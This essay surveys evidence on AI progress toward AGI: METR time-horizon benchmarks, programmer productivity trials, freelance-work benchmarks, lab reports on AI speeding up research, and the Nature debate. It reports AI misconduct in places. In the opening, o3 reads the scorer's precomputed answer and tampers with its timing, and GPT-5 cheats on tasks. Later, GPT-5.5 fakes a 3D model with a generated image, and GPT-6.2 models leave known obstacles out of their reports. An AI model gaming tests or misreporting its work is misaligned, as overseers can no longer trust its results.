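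Cheating by models also makes benchmark results uncertain. In 2025 METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. The model found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the software's timing. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes many cases of cheating by GPT-5, which METR detected by having an AI system review the model's reasoning.

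A tester can count such an attempt as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 20 and fails in 40. Its success rate is then 40%, 60% or 50%, respectively. On a curve with the same slope as Mythos's, the horizon would be about 11, 24 or 16 hours.

Evaluators can count a cheating attempt as a failure, count it as a success, or leave it out, and none of the three is clearly right. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have succeeded honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success gives credit for finding a loophole. If models cheat mostly when they are stuck, leaving those attempts out removes the tasks they find hardest. In June 2026 METR published three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the cheating, and did not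 consider the figures robust.

### Longer tasks and tests of judgement

METR responded to these problems on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research, and concluded that these abilities were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the team added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding.

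Two of the new tests had no automatic checker. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to become a professor at Berkeley, welcomed the move towards more creative tests. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and thought much more work was needed.

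These low scores deserve the same scrutiny as high ones. Most first ideas for a test are probably poor, so it is hard to judge how badly the models did at designing evaluations without knowing how many human designs the same researchers would have accepted. The philosophy test does compare models with people, but people disagree about which philosophical arguments are good, so a model may lose marks for holding a reasonable minority opinion.

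The difference between coding and judgement nonetheless fits how laboratories train models, since reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

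Anyone who extends METR's exponential curve to AGI therefore has to assume that judgement will improve at a similar rate, and a first measurement can't show whether it will. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started near zero and rose within months, so an initial failure doesn't guarantee slow progress. But a program can score every move in ARC's games, whereas METR's own researchers had to decide whether an evaluation was any good.

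## Results in paid work and software projects

A client or manager usually has to decide whether paid work is acceptable. Results from paid work therefore bear most directly on definitions of AGI such as OpenAI's, which requires systems to outperform people at "most economically valuable work". A benchmark score supports the claim that a system meets this definition only if skill at the test carries over to jobs.

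Some researchers have tested whether AI can do a whole job alone, and others have tested whether people get more done with its help. A gain in people's output is weaker evidence about AGI, since a spreadsheet makes accountants much faster but can't replace them. A failure to help is more informative, because if a system could do a programmer's tasks alone, the programmer could hand them over and save most of the time they take.

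### A trial with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of AI help that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers took part, all regular contributors to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real repairs and improvements to make, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for nearly all of the 246 tasks, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

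The programmers defined the tasks in advance, so AI could not improve the result merely by producing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces. The table shows how much people expected AI to change the time per task and how much it did.

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| The programmers' forecast | −24% |
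| The programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

With AI tools, a task that would have taken 100 minutes took about 119. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the trial barely rules out there being no effect. The programmers' mistake about their own speed may stay relevant longer than the slowdown. They had used the tools for many hours and still believed they had saved time, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much faster AI makes them.

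### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning programmers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, it estimates a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both results are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than estimated.

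Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part in the study, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI but two with it. AI cuts the total time by 47%, from 38 hours to 20. If the programmer withholds the long task from a trial, the trial will show no effect.

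METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Other participants ran several AI agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so they could not say exactly how long a task had taken. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up has grown.

The refusals show that programmers value the tools, but they don't measure how much time the tools save. Participants in the first trial also valued them, and some found working with AI less tiring even when it took longer. Still, the 2025 slowdown is no longer reliable evidence about current tools.

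### Freelance projects that AI does alone

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI tested whether AI can complete freelance jobs from start to finish. To build the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work. The final 240 projects, a few of which came from other sources, include animations, product designs, floor plans and music. Half the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 29 hours.

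The researchers left out physical work, jobs that need teamwork or conversations with the client, and work that judges could not easily inspect in a web viewer, such as back-end programming. Because these exclusions cover both work that AI does well and work it may do badly, the results don't estimate the share of all remote work that AI can do.

Each AI system received the client's brief and the files the freelancer had used. Three people then compared its work with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliable judgment than it seems. Two judges who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything.

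The best system in 2025, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. These were mostly cheap. Together they had cost $1,720, out of $143,991 for all the projects, so its success rate by value was 1.2%. Across all the systems, judges found poor quality in 46% of the work and missing parts in 36%. One typical fault was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The systems did best at sound editing, logos, reports and charts.

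Those first results probably understated what the models could do. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in Epoch AI's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the models had only one hour per project and little suitable software. The organisers fixed both problems, but the best score was only about 4% in February 2026. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported that the rate had "barely moved" by the middle of the year.

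In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Each model now had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised its work so it could revise it. Some of the improvement since February may therefore come from this harness. But Opus 4.8 scored only about half as much as Fable 5 in the same harness, though its budget was $50 per project instead of $150.

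Fable 5 still failed on five out of six projects. Under OpenAI's definition, this is strong evidence that AGI had not arrived by July 2026, if "most economically valuable work" includes this kind of design and media work. GPT-6 Astra came out two months later.

The models' success rate was no lower on projects that took people longer. METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI, so it may not apply outside software. The organisers tried an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. For one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D and used an image generator to fake a picture of the result. A judge had to open the 3D model to discover this.

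Results also depend heavily on which jobs a test includes. Brand and Burnham compared three tests of paid work, and the table gives the best scores on them in February 2026.

| Test | Type of work | Average time for a person | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 29 hours | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and company law | 2 hours | 30% |
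| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% |

In GDPval, as in the Remote Labor Index, AI succeeds on a task when judges rate its work at least as good as a professional's. Brand and Burnham argue that even perfect GDPval scores would not show that AI could take over whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained. They expect workers instead to spend more time delegating tasks and checking the results. Someone who knew only the GDPval result might conclude that AI had nearly met OpenAI's definition. In a newer test of professional tasks, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the best model passed 45.9% of 122 tasks.

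### More code for people to review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its programmers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by the number of completed pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that colleagues can review before they join the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 of the company's programmers from January 2024 to April 2026.

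The average number of pull requests per active programmer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month to 44.3. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to others at the company in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods put the average gain at 14–18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

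The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewers filled much of the gap. The share of changes that programmers later had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality didn't collapse, though this measure would miss many faults.

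These figures measure activity, and He and colleagues did not assess how useful the additional code was. Programmers were probably not just splitting their work to meet the target, because changes got larger and more of them added features or fixed bugs.

AI raised output by about 44% in codebases the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. The projects in METR's first trial were about ten years old on average. Project age may therefore explain some of the difference between the two studies' headline results, although the company's programmers also had newer models.

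### From lines of code to software that people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the effect of AI into later stages of software production, using data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. It compares each programmer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from automatic code completion to agents that work alone.

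| Measure | Level with AI, as a multiple of the level without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished versions | 1.3 |

Programmers recorded 180% more sets of changes but released only 30% more finished versions. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

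Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it, X, with human effort, H. If both inputs matter equally at the start, one version of the equation is

Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is the output of the stage. The value of ρ determines how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other. The team's estimate of this elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If X and H both start at 1 and AI doubles X, output rises by only 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by no more than 26% unless people also did more.

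The model assumes that people are the bottleneck, so its fit to the data doesn't prove it. Releases would lag behind commits in the same way if much of the additional code were of little use. A team that releases monthly may put more features into each version, in which case the 30% figure would understate the gain. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

### Why output lags behind test scores

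AI may lack an ability that the work requires or information about the particular job. People may also be slow to review its work or adopt it. Only missing ability is a limit on the system itself, and most of these studies can't cleanly separate it from the other factors.

Slow adoption delays some gains. The company that He's team studied placed no limit on its programmers' use of AI, and still took ten months to come close to its target. AI was estimated to raise output to 1.51 times its earlier level after three months of use and 1.99 times after nine. But slow adoption can't explain the gap between commits and releases, because Demirer's team measured people who had already adopted the tools. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that, at the end of 2024, inexperienced programmers used AI for more of their code than experienced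 ones did (37% against 27%), yet hardly benefited.

The evidence for slow human review is strongest at He's company, where the reviewers' workload doubled. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in the public projects of 224 organisations working on AI, people still reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this difference disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. Colleagues also review code written by people, so the need for review doesn't in itself show that AI lacks ability, though less reliable code needs more careful review.

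METR's first trial found signs that the AI lacked both ability and context. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also said it didn't use unwritten knowledge about their projects, and AI slowed them most on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to measure the effect of each cause.

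A new human contributor would also lack this unwritten knowledge but would gradually pick it up. If a definition of AGI requires learning on the job, a model that can't do so lacks a required ability. Epoch AI tested part of this by giving models its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, which required the models to find relevant information themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The score includes credit for partly finished work, so it doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the tasks without help.

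The Remote Labor Index best separates a lack of ability from other causes of failure. The brief and files had been enough for a freelancer to do the work, no colleague had to approve it, and nobody had to learn a new tool. When a model fails under those conditions, the cause is most likely the model, its harness or its budget. These failures are therefore better evidence of a limit on AI systems than the small rise in software releases is, although they mostly concern visual and audio work. The best score nearly quadrupled between February and July 2026, so the limit was also changing quickly.

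## What AI laboratories record about AI doing their research

Many people who expect AGI within a few years expect AI to help build it. In this process, known as recursive self-improvement, better models would speed up research, which would produce better models, and the pace would keep rising. Suppose AGI would take ten years at the pace of research before AI could help. If AI doubles that pace and nothing else changes, it would take five years. If the pace starts at double and then doubles every year, it would take a little over two.

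A weakness in AI's ability to do AI research therefore counts against more forecasts than a weakness at driving or drawing floor plans. But people use the term "recursive self-improvement" for different things. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it as a system designing and developing its own successor with no human intervention. OpenAI uses it for any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI, which would include helping a programmer fix a bug. By OpenAI's definition, it has plainly begun. The forecasts require either self-improvement without human intervention or a speed-up that keeps growing, and outsiders had very little data on either until the autumn of 2026.

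### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated researcher by March 2028.

The agents worked "under human direction". A person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which agents had succeeded over the previous six months. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, such as deciding what to work on.

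OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published on 18 November, gives success rates for agents working alone. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The table adds two rates from an article on the Russian site ixbt.com, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own").

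| Type of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves finished models | 25% |

Models do best on programming benchmarks, but their rates for writing code are low here. This may be because the software that serves a model to millions of users has to be fast as well as correct, and much of it is probably unlike other companies' code. Karpathy's agents also had trouble with his program because it was unusual. If monitoring jobs also tend to be shorter, length may explain some of the difference between the rows.

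OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose they delegate only monitoring jobs, where agents always succeed 79% of the time, and jobs on serving code, where agents always succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the delegated work, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. The September report describes notable growth in monitoring and technical help, the two easiest categories in the table. It also describes researchers handing over longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the rate. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect was larger.

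The measurements are rough. In the September report, an AI classifier judged from the agents' session records whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If those sessions failed more often than the rest, the published success rates are too high.

### Heavy use and modest acceleration

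OpenAI's researchers value the agents. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up 62% in a month, and the heaviest tenth of users used at least $23,000. The company asked researchers, in separate questions, how much of their team's staff or computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of staff and 30% of computing power. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports another poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024.

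METR's first trial showed that programmers can value tools that slow them down. The agents are far better now, but a preference poll doesn't measure how much time the agents save.

A more direct measure is how fast the company's models improve. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to ixbt.com, progress on OpenAI's internal version of the index has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Meanwhile, the amount of work agents did for each researcher grew elevenfold between May and October, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days of agent time.

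Some of the benefit may not have reached finished models yet, since an idea that helps in October has to go through testing and a long training run first. It might also never arrive in full because, as OpenAI points out, the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and computing power limits how many experiments they can run. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had grown too, so the record can't be credited entirely to agents.

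### A time horizon from two success rates

OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizons. On METR's curve, the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount, b, each time task length doubles. A natural midpoint for tasks of two to four hours is the geometric mean, √(2 × 4), or about 2.8 hours. For tasks of four to eight hours it is about 5.7 hours, exactly twice as long.

In October the log-odds were ln(0.46/0.54) = −0.16 at the first midpoint and ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62 at the second, so b is 0.46. The log-odds are zero at 50%, which corresponds to a task 0.16/0.46 = 0.35 doublings shorter than 2.8 hours, or about 2.2 hours. At 80% the log-odds are 1.39, so the task has to be another 1.39/0.46 = 3 doublings shorter, or about 16 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for March.

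| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 2.8 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success at 5.7 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fall in log-odds per doubling, b | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizons in the table come from extending a line through two points and are not OpenAI's own estimates. The 80% horizon lies far outside the range those points cover. If the October rate for longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be under 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours in both cases, so it is much more reliable than the 80% horizon.

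The same line implies a success rate of about 21% on tasks that take 16 hours, or two working days. A "research intern" that succeeds alone one time in five can still do such tasks for a person who checks its work and sends it back for correction, but nobody could leave it to do them unsupervised.

### Who supplies the ideas

Success rates on delegated tasks do not cover the research that comes before delegation. OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas in its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, the staff who run the first stage of training credited people with every central idea and said models helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the November report, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Infobae, one credited Codex with key insights. Another reported having the main idea but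 said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers responsible for later training and for safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

These are people's accounts of their own work, and most people tend to remember their contribution as larger than it was. Still, the company had an interest in reporting that its product has ideas, and it mostly reported the opposite. The few exceptions are recent. One researcher was sure of being better than the AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

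The researchers' complaints were mostly about judgement too. They said agents lacked "research taste" and produced "AI slop", which a person had to review closely before anyone used it in a larger experiment. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents planned experiments poorly, and that work which looked finished could contain mistakes that took a lot of correcting. Such mistakes take more work to deal with than obvious failures because somebody has to find them first.

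Newer models may not report problems in their work more reliably than older ones. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. He also quotes OpenAI's decision to class one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, as its first released model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety rules, which means the company judged that the model could help a good deal with AI research.

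In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ideas and engineering together by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, and both models have newer successors. Still, the result is consistent with what OpenAI's staff describe and with METR's later finding that none of the evaluations its agents designed was useful. In all three settings, the agents could build things, but the people who had to use the results found the judgement behind them poor.

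### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic let outsiders look much more closely. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, headcount and agent spending, and internal analyses of the company's progress. It also interviewed about 15 staff members.

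The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's separate, less precise overall judgement is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider because it allows for doubts about the index as well as statistical error. METR says that its team disagreed, and that the estimate is the view of most of the people who worked on it.

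Bot Mutiny reports that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR explains the lower figure by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its scores indicated, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would mean the acceleration was smaller than it looks. OpenAI's 17% is also closer to 1.4 than to 1.9, so it would be rash to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

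The estimate depends on models the public can't use. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the safety document for its model Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. People with inside access therefore have an advantage, and outsiders will be able to check the newest data points only if Anthropic releases the models or publishes their scores.

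### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR thinks AI has caused most of the present acceleration. Infobae reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with great uncertainty. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over Anthropic's old pace, so without AI the company would have reached about 1.2 times that pace. METR adds that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

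It states with confidence that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the change. That is useful to know because more computing power is the usual explanation for better models. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two findings may both be right, since a company can spend more on staff, data and small experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs. The economists' analysis doesn't establish how much of the gain came from AI.

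Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. The higher and lower figures could still both be right. If AI made 55% of the research process 12 times faster and did nothing for the other 45%, the whole process would go about twice as fast. That 45% might consist of waiting for experiments to run or deciding which ones to run.

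The 45% of the process that AI does not do would then limit the overall speed. Even if AI did its present share instantly, the process would go only 2.2 times as fast as it would without AI. To go ten times as fast, a laboratory would have to hand over at least 90% of the process to AI, including much of the judgement that OpenAI's researchers say agents lack.

METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). People still did the research, with AI as an assistant. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which METR took to mean that autonomous contributions could become more important soon.

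METR also saw no convincing evidence that shortages of ideas, computing power or data would hold up progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding is still the most significant in the assessment for claims that AGI is near. A one-off doubling of the pace of progress would halve the wait for AGI, however long that is, but the more dramatic forecasts depend on the pace continuing to rise.

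### Conclusions without the evidence

METR submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says that the public now has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but they imply that the better the evidence that AI is speeding up research, the stronger the case for hiding it from outsiders. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

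Some evidence still supports trusting METR's verdict. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. METR also publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its public August risk report, Anthropic had written that AI sped up its research significantly but did not double the pace. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

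The factor was 1.97, just short of two, and few readers of the public report would have guessed it was that close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

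Commercial interest doesn't clearly favor either overstating or understating progress. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like to hear about rapid progress. But it was also calling on the industry to slow down, and a company that admits crossing a warning threshold may have to act on it. OpenAI was in a similar position. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown when the September report appeared.

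### Naam's case against the horizon forecasts

METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, but real research includes many badly specified ones. Ramez Naam, a commentator who neither builds nor tests these systems, argues that the laboratories' own records contradict the best-known forecasts. His *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares what benchmarks would predict with OpenAI's success rates and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its model Gemini 4 Argon.

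METR hasn't been able to measure the newest models, so Naam first predicts their 80% time horizon, the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time. Among the models METR did test, this horizon doubled with every five additional points on Epoch's index, and Naam extends that rule to the later models. He then compares the predictions with the 80% time horizons of agents inside the companies, which he puts at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The predicted horizons are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that describes a very rapid take-off, was off by a factor of more than 100.

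Naam's 16 minutes happens to match the horizon calculated above, but he reached it differently, by raising OpenAI's figures to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. The allowance matters because an 80% horizon is a demanding measure when some failures are due to how researchers posed the tasks. If 15% of all tasks were impossible as posed, the October success rates on the rest would be 54% and 41%, and the two-point method would give an 80% horizon of 33 minutes instead of 16.

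Some of the 33-fold gap also comes from differences in measurement. METR's longest measured 80% horizon is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times Naam's 16 minutes. The rest of the gap comes from extending the rule to newer models. Specialists may also work ten times as fast as the programmers METR times. An OpenAI researcher is a specialist in OpenAI's code, so 16 minutes of that person's work might take a newcomer nearly three hours. Naam mentions this and correctly replies that a factor of ten is not enough to explain a factor of 33, but it would reduce the gap to a factor of about three.

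He also grants that the forecasters anticipated some of this, since *AI 2027* warned that benchmark times and real times might differ a great deal.

A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would only delay the progress that the forecasts predict. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, as several estimates for 2026 suggest, real work would lag behind the benchmarks by about 20 months. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

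The two-point estimates for March and October are consistent with his view at 80% success, where the horizon rose from 13 minutes to 16. At that rate, the horizon would take over a year and a half to double. At 50% success, however, it rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months, nearly as fast as METR's. Both trends are calculated from the same four percentages. Agents have become much more likely to complete long tasks, while many short ones still seem to go wrong, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with length. Changes in the tasks that researchers delegate could have produced some of either trend.

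The success rate a laboratory needs depends on how it uses its agents. A researcher who runs several at once and checks everything can gain a lot from work that succeeds half the time, if checking is quick. People at both companies work roughly this way, which is why Naam's 16 minutes and METR's doubling can both be true. A laboratory that wanted agents to run the whole process would need a success rate far above 80%, because each result feeds into the next and nobody would be there to catch bad work.

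## The 2026 dispute over whether AGI has arrived

While METR was at Anthropic working out how much AI sped up research, others were arguing over whether AGI had arrived. The dispute began early in 2026 with an essay in *Nature*. It intensified in September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and again in November, when a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### The exchange in Nature

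The essay *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, cites, among other evidence, that language models now pass the Turing test. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time after five-minute conversations.

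The argument for behavioural evidence is that people have little else to go on when they judge each other's intelligence. Nobody inspects a colleague's brain before calling her intelligent, so it seems unfair to demand more of a machine that does well at conversation, law, mathematics and programming.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reject this argument. They say that a benchmark isolates a narrow skill, that developers train for well-known benchmarks, and that a system can pass the Turing test with tricks, as with Eugene Goostman, a 2014 chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy to give itself an excuse for odd answers. Jones and Bergen's experiment partly supports them. GPT-4.5 reached 73% only when the prompt told it to play a particular sort of person. The same model managed 36% without that instruction, so the difference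 came from how well it acted a part.

Their second premise is historical. AGI used to mean flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and they think recent writers have weakened the term by equating it with benchmark scores or paid work. They cite a definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, which gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more, but an agent must succeed in many different ones to score well.

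This definition supports the point about breadth but fits badly with their third premise, that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. V depends only on what the agent does, so two agents that always act alike get the same score, even if one reasons and the other looks up its answers in an enormous table.

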